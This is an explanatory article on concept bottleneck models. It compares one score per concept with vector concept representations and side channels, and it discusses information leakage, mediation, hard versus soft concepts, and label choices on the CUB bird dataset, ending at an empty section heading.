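# Concept bottlenecks and wide concept representations: how width affects a prediction's dependence on concepts

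## How concept models predict, and what width means

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts concepts, which are properties of the input with human-readable names, and then computes its answer from those predictions. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might be a red belly, a crest and a cone-shaped bill, and the answer is the species. Researchers in interpretable machine learning study these models because a person can check the predicted concepts. If the network missed the crest, the person can correct that prediction and get a new answer.

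In 2009, some systems for recognising faces and animals first predicted named attributes and then used them to reach an answer, but networks that go straight from pixels to answer soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea by resizing one layer of a deep network to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that ties each unit to its concept. The literature has grown quickly since, and in *What's in the Bottle?* Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 works.

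The 2020 design passes each concept to the last part of the network as a single number. Many later designs pass a vector per concept or add numbers that belong to no concept, mostly because a narrow layer can reduce accuracy. The open question is how the added width affects the model's dependence on its concepts.

### Encoder, score and label predictor

A concept model might be given a photograph of a northern cardinal, a red bird with a crest, whose crest is lying flat. The encoder, $g$, turns the pixels into the concept layer, where each concept has a score. The score is usually the estimated probability that the concept is present, such as 0.95 for red belly, 0.2 for crest and 0.6 for cone-shaped bill. The label predictor, $f$, predicts the species from the concept layer, so the whole model is $\hat y = f(g(x))$. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, $g$ is a large image-recognition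 network and $f$ is a single linear layer, which computes one weighted sum per species.

Suppose that, to choose between the cardinal and the summer tanager (also red, but without a crest), the label predictor computes

$$4 \cdot \text{crest} + 2 \cdot \text{bill} - 3$$

and answers "cardinal" when the result is positive. Here it is −1, so the model answers "tanager". If a birdwatcher sets the crest score to 1, the sum becomes 2.2 and the answer changes to "cardinal". Such a replacement of a predicted concept value by a chosen one is an intervention. It edits a number inside the model and makes no claim about what would happen if someone changed the bird. The red belly, meanwhile, has weight zero in this choice because both species have it. The model displays a correct and confident score for it that makes no difference here.

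Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a general form that covers most later designs. The encoder outputs $k$ concept representations of $m$ numbers each, an array in $\mathbb{R}^{k \times m}$. A scoring function $s$ computes the $k$ scores from that array, and the label predictor receives the array itself. With $m = 1$, and $s$ leaving the numbers as they are, this is the scalar bottleneck of 2020, in which the displayed score and the label predictor's input are the same number. (Some scalar models pass on the logit, the unbounded number from which the probability comes. The two determine each other.)

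With $m = 16$, the crest is represented by a vector of sixteen numbers, which $s$ reduces to 0.2 for display, but the label predictor receives all sixteen. At best, training guarantees that the crest score can be recovered from this vector, which may also contain other information. Interventions also require another design decision. A scalar can be overwritten directly, but many vectors have a crest score of 1, so the designer must choose which one to insert. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), for instance, describes a design that learns one vector for "present" and another for "absent".

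### Two losses and three ways to train

Training requires photographs labelled with both species and concepts. The concept loss penalises the gap between predicted and true concepts, and the task loss penalises wrong species predictions. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two losses.

- **Independent training** fits the encoder on the concept loss and, separately, fits the label predictor on the true concept labels. The two parts meet only at test time, when the label predictor receives predicted concepts instead of true ones.
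- **Sequential training** fits the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor on the encoder's predictions.
- **Joint training** fits both at once by minimising the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss. As $\lambda$ goes to zero the model becomes an ordinary classifier, and as it grows without limit the model approaches the sequential one.

The schemes differ in how much information besides the concepts can influence the prediction. An independently trained label predictor is trained only on zeros and ones, so it can't learn what the difference between a crest score of 0.85 and one of 0.95 might indicate about the species. A sequentially trained predictor can learn this if the difference is informative. In joint training, the task loss also adjusts the encoder, which can make the difference informative.

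On the bird data, the independent and sequential models of Koh and colleagues misclassified 24.0 and 24.3 percent of test photographs. The joint model misclassified 19.9 percent, and a comparable network trained without concepts misclassified 17.5 percent. Joint training therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy, with a slightly lower concept error (3.1 percent against 3.4). The task loss may have taught the encoder to recognise the concepts better, or the scores may have come to carry information besides the concepts. Concept error cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls.

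### Three kinds of width

Width is the count of numbers that reach the label predictor:

$$\text{width} = k \cdot m + k'$$

where $k$ is the number of concepts, $m$ the numbers per concept, and $k'$ the size of any side channel, meaning extra numbers tied to no named concept. A model with 112 scalar concepts has width 112. Sixteen numbers per concept make that 1,792. A "wider" model may have more of any of the three, and papers often mean different ones.

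*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) varies $m$, the number of values used to represent each concept, for example comparing 1 with 16. Increasing $m$ does not change the list of concepts. The stated purpose of the extra values is to encode how a concept appears as well as whether it appears, such as whether a crest is raised or flattened.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) varies the number of concepts, comparing 50 with 200. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) contains a proposition that if a linear classifier can separate the classes using image embeddings of dimension $d$, then a number of random concept vectors proportional to $d$ preserves that separability with high probability. A scalar bottleneck with enough named concepts can therefore support accurate predictions without forcing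 them to depend on what the names mean.

The side channel is a response to an incomplete concept set, one that predicts the answer less well than the input does even when every concept is known perfectly. For example, red belly, crest and cone-shaped bill do not separate the cardinal from the pyrrhuloxia, a mostly grey relative that has all three. Formally, a complete set requires the species to be independent of the image once the concepts are known, and Knab and colleagues describe this as an implicit assumption of the whole design. When the assumption fails, the side channel's few unnamed numbers can supply the missing information about grey plumage. They can also duplicate information about the crest, which is why Koh and colleagues warned that a side channel prevents clean intervention on a single concept.

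Confusing these kinds of width makes compatible findings seem contradictory. In the simulations of Makonnen and colleagues, estimates of leakage, the surplus information defined below, were generally lower with 200 concepts than with 50. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) says that using a vector per concept tends to amplify leakage. These findings don't conflict, because the first concerns $k$ and the second $m$. The simulations are also weak evidence about trained networks, because they tested the leakage measure on "predicted" concepts generated by a formula with a known amount of leakage built in.

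### Leakage

Leakage is information in a concept's representation beyond what the concept's true value carries. The standard definitions use mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which is how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$, measured here in bits. It is zero when $A$ and $B$ are independent, and it never exceeds the entropy (total uncertainty) of either.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, separated two types. Write $C_i$ for the true value of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ for its learned representation and $Y$ for the true answer. Task leakage occurs when the representation is more informative about the answer than the concept is:

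$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Interconcept leakage occurs when it is more informative about some other concept than the true value is:

$$I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j), \quad i \neq j$$

The indices $i$ and $j$ must differ, because if $i = j$, the right-hand side would be the entropy of the concept itself, which the left-hand side cannot exceed.

A small example shows both types of leakage. Suppose there are four equally common species: the cardinal (red, crested), the summer tanager (red, no crest), the blue jay (crested, not red) and the crow (neither). Knowing whether a bird has a crest gives one bit of information about its species and none about whether it is red. Now suppose the crest score is 0.95 for cardinals, 0.85 for jays, 0.15 for tanagers and 0.05 for crows. A threshold of 0.5 classifies the crest correctly every time, but the exact score also identifies the species, which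 takes two bits, and so also shows whether the bird is red. The score therefore has one bit of task leakage and one bit of interconcept leakage, despite its perfect concept accuracy.

Trained networks do something similar. Parisini and colleagues had models learn two binary concepts and a task whose answer was yes if either concept was present. When the concept loss had little weight ($\lambda = 0.01$), the scores for one concept were distributed more like the answer than like the concept itself.

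Each definition has a corresponding score between 0 and 1. The concepts-task score for a concept is the surplus $I(\hat C_i; Y) - I(C_i; Y)$ divided by the entropy of the answer, with negative values set to zero. In the four-species case, the crest scores 0.5. The interconcept score compares the mutual information between two learned representations, $I(\hat C_i; \hat C_j)$, with that between the two true concepts, $I(C_i; C_j)$, after scaling each term by the entropies involved. This differs slightly from the inequality above, which uses the information between a learned representation and a true concept.

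Makonnen and colleagues instead define leakage for the whole layer, as $I(Y; \hat C \mid C)$, the information the predicted concepts give about the answer beyond what all the true concepts give. By this measure the four-species case has no leakage, because crest and redness together determine the species. Unlike the per-concept definition, this one doesn't count information about one concept that is carried in another concept's score. The whole-layer definition is the relevant one for checking whether the concept set explains the answer, but the per-concept definition is the relevant one for overwriting the crest score, because that also destroys the information the score carried about redness.

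Concepts-task leakage does not measure how much a prediction depends on the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for an energy-based variant, each from a single training run. The variant's score is nearly perfect because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

### Mediation

Mediation, a term from statistics, is the part of an input's causal effect on the answer that passes through the concepts. Suppose the reference input is a photograph of a tanager and the new input is a photograph of a cardinal. The total effect is the change in the model's output when the cardinal replaces the tanager. Under the definitions in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), the direct effect is the change when the cardinal is the input but the concept layer keeps the values it had for the tanager.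 The indirect effect is the change when the tanager remains the input but the concept layer takes the values it would have for the cardinal. These effects are easy to measure in a network by running both photographs and copying the concept layer from one run into the other, whereas in medicine nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

The usual summary is

$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{indirect effect}$$

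Pearl shows that this holds for linear models but not in general. Suppose a label predictor answers "cardinal" only if the crest score and a side-channel number are both high, and both are low for the tanager. Switching only the side channel or only the concepts to the cardinal's values doesn't change the answer, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero. But switching both changes the answer. In the nonlinear case, the total effect is exactly the indirect effect of going from tanager to cardinal minus the direct effect of going back. Rountree and colleagues split the indirect effect by concept and add a separate term for such interactions.

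A model with no side channel has the form $f(g(x))$, so its direct effect is zero by construction, whether it uses one number per concept or a thousand. Showing that the whole effect passes through the concept layer therefore can't distinguish a narrow model from a wide one. The important choice is which quantity to treat as the mediator. Rountree and colleagues use the entire representation of each concept. Someone who sees only the crest score may want that score to be the mediator, in which case any other information in the crest's sixteen numbers bypasses it. The two choices are the same for a scalar bottleneck but differ for vectors, and most of the dispute over vectors comes from that difference.

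### Presence, use and evidence

"The model relies on the crest" can mean three things, each of which needs a different test: the crest is present in the representation, the label predictor uses it, or the crest score depends on the part of the picture that shows the crest.

Presence is the easiest to check. Researchers compare concept scores with true labels, for example by measuring concept recall, the share of present concepts that the model marks as present. They also train probes, which are small classifiers that predict a concept from the representation. If a probe succeeds, the representation contains information about that concept.

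A classifier can report a concept without using it to make its prediction. Rountree and colleagues give the example of a classifier that reports red plumage for every cardinal but bases its prediction on the crest. To find out whether a classifier uses a concept, one has to change the representation and see whether the prediction changes.

Evidence concerns the input end of the model, where the encoder computes concept scores from the image. An encoder could compute its crest score from the bill, because the two go together in the training photographs, and still predict the crest accurately. Espinosa Zarlenga cites work from 2021 that used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels a prediction is sensitive to, and found that high concept accuracy does not imply reliance on the concept's own features. Intervening on a concept score can't reveal which features the encoder used, because it replaces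 the score the encoder computed from them.

### The bird dataset and its two sets of labels

Most of the experiments use CUB, the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset of 2011. Caltech lists 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each with 312 yes-or-no attributes. The technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, divides the attributes into 28 groups, such as belly colour.

Koh and colleagues explain that the CUB labels are noisy because each annotation came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and workers disagreed on colors such as red and rufous. They therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They then kept the attributes present in at least 10 species, which left 112. Later work largely adopted these 112 concepts, so "concept accuracy on CUB" usually means agreement with the per-species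 labels. Per-image labels are the original annotations, including the noise. Under either scheme, most concepts are absent from most photographs. The processed labels average roughly nine negatives for each positive, so a model that always predicted "absent" would be about 90% accurate.

Voting removes real differences along with the noise. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points to variation between sexes and plumages, and argues that labels per image are better supervision because a concept should be visible in the picture. For example, female cardinals are mostly brown, but if most cardinal photographs show males, the vote gives every cardinal a red belly. An encoder that looks at a female and reports no red belly is then marked wrong, while one that recognises the species by its bill and reports a red belly is marked right. *A Closer Look at the Intervention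 Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) accepts voting as an aid to performance but warns that it can harm fairness in some cases.

The choice of labels also affects the other quantities. Under per-species labels, the species determines every concept, so $I(C_i; Y)$ equals the concept's entropy, which is at most one bit. Per-image labels generally give a different baseline, so the same trained model can show a different amount of task leakage. The labels also affect interventions, because "correcting" a concept on CUB usually means inserting the species' value, which for the brown female would be a red belly. Koh and colleagues set concepts not visible in the photograph to zero, but still call their intervention results optimistic, partly because they assume that all birds of a species share the same concepts.

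## The case for one number per concept

In a scalar bottleneck, the label predictor receives only the displayed scores, so two photographs with the same scores get the same answer, however much they differ in background, lighting or pose. A reader who has the scores and the label predictor's weights therefore has everything that determines the answer, and can recompute it by hand if the predictor is linear.

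### A worked example

Take three concepts (crest, white belly and black crown) and two species, the blue jay and Steller's jay. Both have crests, but the blue jay has a whitish belly and Steller's jay has a black crown. Suppose a linear label predictor has learned these weights, and the encoder produces these scores for a photograph:

| | Crest | White belly | Black crown | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
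| Score | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | |
| Weight for blue jay | 2 | 3 | −2 | 1.8 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9 |
| Weight for Steller's jay | 2 | −2 | 3 | 1.8 − 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.4 |

Steller's jay wins by 0.5. Subtracting one row of weights from the other shows that the crest contributes nothing to this margin, the belly contributes −1.5 and the crown +2.0. Suppose a birdwatcher sees a white belly and raises the belly score from 0.3 to 1. The margin changes by −5 × 0.7 = −3.5, so the blue jay wins by 3. The birdwatcher could have calculated this before making the correction, and the same increase in the belly score would change the margin by the same amount in any other photograph.

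A model can display concepts without letting users change its prediction by editing them. Koh and colleagues also trained networks that predicted species directly and learned the concepts as a side task. These misclassified 16.2 percent of the test birds, fewer than any of the bottleneck models. But editing a concept prediction in such a network does not change the predicted species, because the species prediction is not computed from the concepts.

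A correction is simplest when the label predictor receives probabilities. Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models passed on logits instead, and a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. To mark a concept as present, the researchers therefore used the 95th percentile of its logits in the training data, a choice they call ad hoc. Corrections worked better in a joint model that passed on probabilities, but its error was 22.4 percent, compared with 19.9 percent for the joint model that passed on logits.

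The same arithmetic works with 112 concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) explains a bird prediction by multiplying each concept's weight by the difference between its probability in the photograph and its average probability over the training images. For a rose-breasted grosbeak, the largest contributions came from the belly and breast not having a solid pattern. Several other top contributions also came from absent concepts, so a reader who looked only at the concepts marked as present would miss much of the explanation.

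A narrow bottleneck can also be as accurate as an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues predicted the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts that radiologists use to grade it. The typical error was 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3 for the sequential and joint bottleneck models, against 0.441 for a network trained without concepts. A bottleneck can also improve accuracy when image backgrounds change. The same researchers pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 percent of the birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50 percent. Koh and colleagues explain that each concept occurs in many species, and so in front of many backgrounds, which weakens its association with any one of them.

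### What a probability can carry

All of this concerns the path from the photograph to the answer and doesn't establish what the numbers on that path encode. A probability can carry more information than yes or no, as with the crest scores that identified four species.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models to predict the severity of knee arthritis from a single concept each and compared them with predictors that received that concept's true value. The jointly trained models predicted severity much better, with errors between 0.44 and 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the true values. Models trained sequentially or independently did about as well as the true values, which suggested that joint training caused the difference.

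Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that even a sequentially trained model can use information beyond the concepts' true values. They trained a model to tell odd from even MNIST handwritten digits using two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so their true values could not be used to predict the label with better than 50 percent accuracy, the same as guessing. The sequentially trained model reached 69 percent, although its label predictor received only the two concept probabilities.

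A network's probability for "is 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, and images of different digits lie at different distances. In this experiment, the "is 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most. Position along that direction was enough by itself to tell odd from even with 86 percent accuracy. The scores therefore retain some of the layout of the data even when the encoder isn't trained to put it there, and the label predictor learns to use it.

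In a second test, Mahinpei and colleagues used points in a plane with three mutually exclusive concepts. Task accuracy was 74.5 percent using the true concepts, but 95.9 percent using the concept scores predicted by a sequential model. Squeezing those scores into the range from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy to 89.5 percent. The extra accuracy thus depends on engineering choices, so high task accuracy is poor evidence that the named concepts matter for the task.

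An incomplete concept set makes the problem worse. In a third test, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had scores for only two of them. Knowing the true values of those two allows at most 75 percent accuracy, because the third concept decides the answer in half of the cases. Jointly trained models exceeded 90 percent when the concept loss had a low weight, because each of the two scores also carried information about the missing concept.

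### The blobs test

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, reduced the geometry to one concept and four clusters of points. The concept is whether a point lies in the upper or the lower half of the plane. Each half contains one cluster of each class, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the class. But in the lower half, class 0 is farther from the dividing line than class 1, and in the upper half it is nearer, so the classes run 0, 1, 0, 1 from the lowest score to the highest.

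The label predictor in this test gave each point the majority class of the three training points with the most similar scores. With probabilities as input, it was right 85.6 percent of the time, averaged over 20 runs. After the researchers rounded each probability to 0 or 1, it was right 49.5 percent of the time, which is chance level. They repeated the digit experiment, with 3 and 4 as the absent digits, and got 67.3 percent accuracy with probabilities and 50.5 percent with rounded values.

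A linear label predictor would have exploited less of this, because it can make only one cut along a single score. When the clusters' labels are in the order 0, 1, 0, 1, one cut classifies at most three of the four clusters correctly. That is still 75 percent accuracy from a concept that should be worthless, so a simple label predictor only reduces the problem.

### Hard concepts and the k-bit limit

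The direct reply is to pass on only yes or no. The literature calls probabilities soft concepts and zeros and ones hard concepts. If the encoder rounds each of $k$ scores, the layer can take only $2^k$ different patterns, so

$$I(X; \hat C) \le H(\hat C) \le k \text{ bits}$$

where $X$ is the input and $H$ is entropy. The three jay concepts allow eight patterns, or three bits. A soft score has no such ceiling. In principle, a single one could take 200 distinguishable levels, one for each species.

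Concepts rounded to 0 or 1 can still carry more information than the task label requires. Picking one of 200 species takes about 7.6 bits, and 112 hard concepts can carry up to 112. If the task loss could adjust the encoder, eight concepts would be enough to encode the species number in binary. Independent training prevents this because the task loss never reaches the encoder. Parisini and colleagues write that hard models cannot leak by definition, and their definition includes both the rounding and the independent training.

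Other researchers say that hard concepts do leak. Makonnen and colleagues describe the leakage as real but weaker, and Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) object in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* that irrelevant hard concepts can convey the class. This objection goes back to another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, who cut the space of digit images with random planes and treated the side on which an image fell as a "concept". Accuracy on odd versus even was 55.8 percent with the yes-or-no value of one such concept, 78.3 percent with the yes-or-no values of 100, and 92.4 percent with soft scores for the same 100.

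Much of this disagreement is about how to define leakage. The true value of a random concept carries information about the digit, so there is no information beyond that value, and the remedy is a better list of concepts. Sun and colleagues fix in advance which concepts may count towards which class. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as label information that soft scores have and hard ones lack, so hard models have zero leakage by definition.

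Rounding limits the amount of information in a concept score, but the encoder's mistakes can still be informative. If an encoder reports a red belly for every cardinal, including the brown females, its hard score carries more information about the species than the true belly colour does. This is leakage under the inequality of Parisini and colleagues.

### What hard concepts cost

Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. In the jay example, the scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4 become 1, 0 and 0. Both species then have a sum of 2, and the slight lean towards Steller's jay disappears. Lockhart and colleagues built a version of the blobs where the two clusters of one class lie on top of each other, so their concept can't be determined from the input, and uncertainty about it indicates that class. With rounded scores, accuracy was 51.9 percent. They then ran the concept network repeatedly with random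 units switched off, rounded each result and passed on the average. This raised accuracy to 95.2 percent, while accuracy on the original blobs stayed at chance.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) handles doubt in a similar way. Its hard model samples 200 patterns of zeros and ones from the concept probabilities instead of rounding them, predicts the answer from each pattern and averages the results. For the jay photograph, this would give Steller's jay a probability of about 55 percent instead of a tie. However, the $k$-bit limit now applies to each pattern and not to the averaged answer, which again depends on the exact probabilities. The protection comes instead from independent training, which never exposes the label predictor to those probabilities.

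On CUB, this hard model identified 79.5 percent of the birds, against 82.7 percent for the best jointly trained soft model. The real gap may be larger, because the hard model had a two-layer label predictor and the soft models had a linear one. With the extra layer, the simple arithmetic of the jay example also no longer works. Havasi and colleagues attribute the gap to incomplete concept sets and to encoders that predict each concept separately, and so can't represent that two concepts are mutually exclusive. To address the second cause, they had the encoder predict the concepts one at a time, using the earlier predictions for each new one, and accuracy rose to 81.7 percent.

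In later comparisons, the accuracy lost by using hard concepts depended mostly on the concept set. Park reports accuracies of 67.3 percent for a hard model and 67.5 percent for a soft one on CUB, and 38.0 and 39.3 percent on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Park's own model also uses hard concepts but learns which ones tend to occur together, and it reached 72.4 percent on CUB.

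The results are very different when there are too few concepts. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on PartImageNet, which has 40 concepts for 158 classes. Even a predictor given the true concepts was right only about 12 percent of the time. Hard models reached 9 to 10 percent and showed almost no leakage. The soft scalar model had a concept accuracy of 99 percent and reached 71 percent on the classes, close to an unrestricted network's 77 percent. Since the true concepts alone give only 12 percent, most of the soft model's performance can't come from its concepts' yes-or-no values. The hard models' low accuracy reflects the limits of the concept set, which the soft model's score hides, so it would be misleading to blame the gap of about 60 points on hard concepts.

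### How far the guarantee reaches

A scalar layer guarantees, for every input and without any test, that the answer is computed from the displayed scores. A network that shows concepts beside its answer lacks this guarantee. One number per concept may also leave less room for surplus information than a vector does. *Measuring What Matters* reports leakage scores of 0.052 for a scalar model and 0.098 for a model with a vector per concept, though these come from a single training run.

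But the layer does not guarantee that each score measures only the concept it is named after. The sums for the two jays would be just as exact if the "black crown" score had come to track the colour of the belly. Hard concepts come closer to guaranteeing this, but they discard information about uncertainty and sometimes reduce accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* calls them an ad hoc limit on information and proposes training representations to be minimal instead.

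## The case for a vector per concept

Supporters of vectors argue that a narrow layer lacks capacity, which can refer to two separate problems. The concepts may leave out facts that the answer depends on, or the label predictor may be too simple to combine the numbers it receives. A vector per concept can relieve both problems, but each has other remedies.

### What missing concepts cost

A model confined to the true values of red belly, crest and cone-shaped bill has to guess between the cardinal and the pyrrhuloxia. What such a model misses is the conditional mutual information

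$$I(Y; X \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X, C)$$

where $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows the concepts, and $H(Y \mid X, C)$ is what remains for someone who also sees the image. The difference is exactly the gap between the lowest average log loss (the usual task loss) that a predictor can reach from the true concepts and the lowest it can reach with the image as well.

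To turn leftover uncertainty into a rate of wrong answers, one can use Fano's inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call the oldest and arguably the most versatile tool for proving that a task is impossible. Suppose a predictor picks one of $L$ species from the concepts and is wrong with probability $p$. Someone who has its guess can describe the true species by saying whether the guess is wrong and, if so, which of the other $L - 1$ species is right. This gives the full form, for which *Quantum information theory* has a short proof:

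$$H(Y \mid C) \le H_b(p) + p \log_2 (L - 1)$$

Here $H_b(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. It never exceeds one bit, and *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning* (2022) uses that fact to reach the better-known version:

$$p \ge \frac{H(Y \mid C) - 1}{\log_2 L}$$

With 200 species, $\log_2 L$ is about 7.64. If the concepts leave four bits of uncertainty about the species, the error is at least $3 / 7.64$, or about 39 percent. The full form of the bound gives 39.7 percent. No label predictor that uses only the true concepts can have a lower error, however much data it is trained on.

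The true error can be far above this lower bound. If four bits remain because the concepts narrow the bird down to 16 equally likely species, the best guess is wrong 94 percent of the time. The error equals the bound only in the unusual case where one species has a 60 percent chance and the other 199 share the rest equally. The simple version of the bound is also uninformative when one bit or less remains. With $L = 2$ and one bit left, it is zero, yet choosing between a cardinal and a pyrrhuloxia by coin flip is wrong half the time.

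On CUB, researchers have to shorten the concept list to see this effect. When concepts are labelled per species, each species has its own profile of 112 concepts, so the full set is enough to identify the species. Espinosa Zarlenga kept a random 7 of the 28 groups of mutually exclusive concepts, such as the possible wing colours, which left 22 concepts. An independently trained scalar model identified 47.6 percent of the birds. A model with the same 22 scores and a side channel of 500 numbers, trained partly on the answers it gave after every concept was corrected, identified 73.3 percent.

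Fano's bound for the true concepts does not apply to every scalar model, because soft scores can carry more information than the true values do, as the PartImageNet results showed. An incomplete set of concepts is therefore a reason to let other information reach the label predictor, but it doesn't favour vectors over soft scores, a side channel or a longer list of concepts.

### Bits are rarely the shortage

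The model is usually limited by which information the concept layer passes on, and seldom by how much, though papers often state the capacity argument as a matter of quantity. Naming one of 200 equally common species takes 7.6 bits, and 22 yes-or-no concepts can carry up to 22. The grouping in Espinosa Zarlenga's set lowers that number, but if exactly one concept in each of the seven groups is true, there are still up to 2,916 possible patterns (11.5 bits), enough for 14 per species. The shortened list fails because different species have the same values on those particular concepts.

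Soft scores don't even have this limit. Park tested label-free concept bottleneck models, which get their concept scores from a general image-and-text model instead of human labels. When he replaced each score with a typical value for the concept's true label, accuracy fell sharply. The label predictor had been using class information in the exact scores, although each concept had only one score.

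The quantity argument has some experimental support. In *Concept Embedding Models*, estimates of $I(X; \hat C)$, the information that the concept layer holds about the image, rose steadily during training for the vector model and for a hybrid with a side channel. Scalar models tended to lose information about the input. So did a network as wide as the vector model but trained without concept labels, so width alone can't explain the difference. The estimates are also hard to interpret. A trained network's output is a fixed function of its input, so for continuous values the estimate is infinite unless researchers add noise. The paper acknowledges this, notes that the estimates also grow with the layer's width, and compensates with noise whose variance is proportional to the width. A comparison between a layer of 2 numbers and one of 256 therefore partly reflects the choice of noise.

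### What a linear label predictor can combine

The geometric version of the argument is sounder. A linear label predictor computes every species' score as a weighted sum of the same inputs. With one number per concept, $k$ concepts let the 200 species scores vary in at most $k$ independent directions, or 22 directions for 22 concepts. With $m$ numbers per concept, the limit rises to $k \cdot m$. At $m = 16$ the limit is 352, which exceeds 200 and so no longer restricts the scores.

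Even so, 22 directions can be enough. With one number per concept, a linear label predictor can separate any number of species, provided that each species has a different pattern of true concepts and the encoder makes no mistakes. For each species, the predictor uses a weight of +1 for every concept the species has and −1 for every concept it lacks, then subtracts the number of concepts it has. The resulting score is minus the number of concepts on which the species disagrees with the photograph, so the right species scores zero and all the others score less. In the full CUB set with per-species labels, every species does have a different pattern.

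The restriction matters when a single answer covers several unlike patterns. The simplest case is exclusive or (XOR), where the answer is yes if exactly one of two concepts is present. Write $s(c_1, c_2)$ for the label predictor's score. Every weighted sum satisfies

$$s(1,0) + s(0,1) = s(0,0) + s(1,1)$$

but the task requires both terms on the left to be positive and both on the right to be negative. In a test of this task in *Concept Embedding Models*, soft scalar models were right 51.4 percent of the time and vector models 99.2 percent, although the two concepts determine the answer completely.

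Vectors can solve this task only through leakage. The linear label predictor still adds up a contribution from each concept's vector, so if each vector reflected only its own concept, the equation above would hold for the vectors too. At least one vector must therefore also encode the other concept, which is interconcept leakage by the definition of Parisini and colleagues. The encoder has in effect computed the XOR before the label predictor is applied. A label predictor with one hidden layer could compute the XOR from two scalars, but a reader could no longer follow its prediction as a weighted sum.

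Longer concept lists also add dimensions, and *VLG-CBM* (2024) proves that a linear classifier can work with even random, untrained concepts if there are enough of them. The number a model needs in practice seems to depend more on the representation than on the task. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a method that picks concepts by how well they reconstruct the image representation. It reports reasonable accuracy with 50 scalar concepts and little improvement beyond 300, regardless of the number of classes. If the dimension of the class scores were the main constraint, tasks with more classes should have needed more concepts.

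A narrow layer can also help when data are scarce. In *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar analyse linear models in which each concept is a direction in the image representation. Part of the error comes from the part of the ideal predictor that lies outside the span of these directions, and this error matters more as the number of training examples grows. With few examples, the benefit of having less to learn outweighs it. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, sets of fewer than 100 concepts did best with little data, and sets of more than 200 did best with more.

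### How a concept embedding model works

Concept embedding models, introduced in 2022, build a vector for each concept in five steps.

1. An image network turns the photograph into a list of numbers, $h$.
2. For each concept $i$, two small layers compute two vectors of $m$ numbers from $h$: $\hat c_i^+$ for "present" and $\hat c_i^-$ for "absent".
3. A scoring function, the same one for every concept, reads both vectors and outputs the concept score $\hat p_i$, between 0 and 1.
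4. The model mixes the two vectors in proportion to the score: $\hat c_i = \hat p_i \, \hat c_i^+ + (1 - \hat p_i)\, \hat c_i^-$.
5. A linear label predictor receives all $k$ mixed vectors, which makes $k \cdot m$ numbers.

A person corrects a concept by setting its score to 1 or 0, which turns the mixture into one of the two pure vectors. A procedure called RandInt prepares the model for this by making random interventions during training. Each time the model processes a training photograph, each concept's true label has a 25 percent chance of replacing its predicted score in step 4. When it does, the task loss adjusts only the vector for the true state, so birds that have the concept are used to train its "present" vector and birds that lack it are used to train its "absent" vector.

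For the cardinal whose crest is lying flat, suppose $m = 2$, the crest's "present" vector is (2, 0), its "absent" vector is (0, 1) and its score is 0.2. The mixture is then (0.4, 0.8). If the label predictor adds the first number and subtracts the second when comparing cardinal with tanager, the crest contributes −0.4. Setting the score to 1 changes the contribution to +2.

The model computes both vectors separately for each photograph. Another bird might have the "present" vector (1, 3), and then the same correction would give a contribution of −2. In a scalar bottleneck, a crest score of 1 contributes the same amount to the sum for every bird. The vectors are meant to vary between photographs so that they can carry information the concept list omits. The layer therefore still carries information from the image after someone has corrected every concept.

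### What the 2022 experiments found

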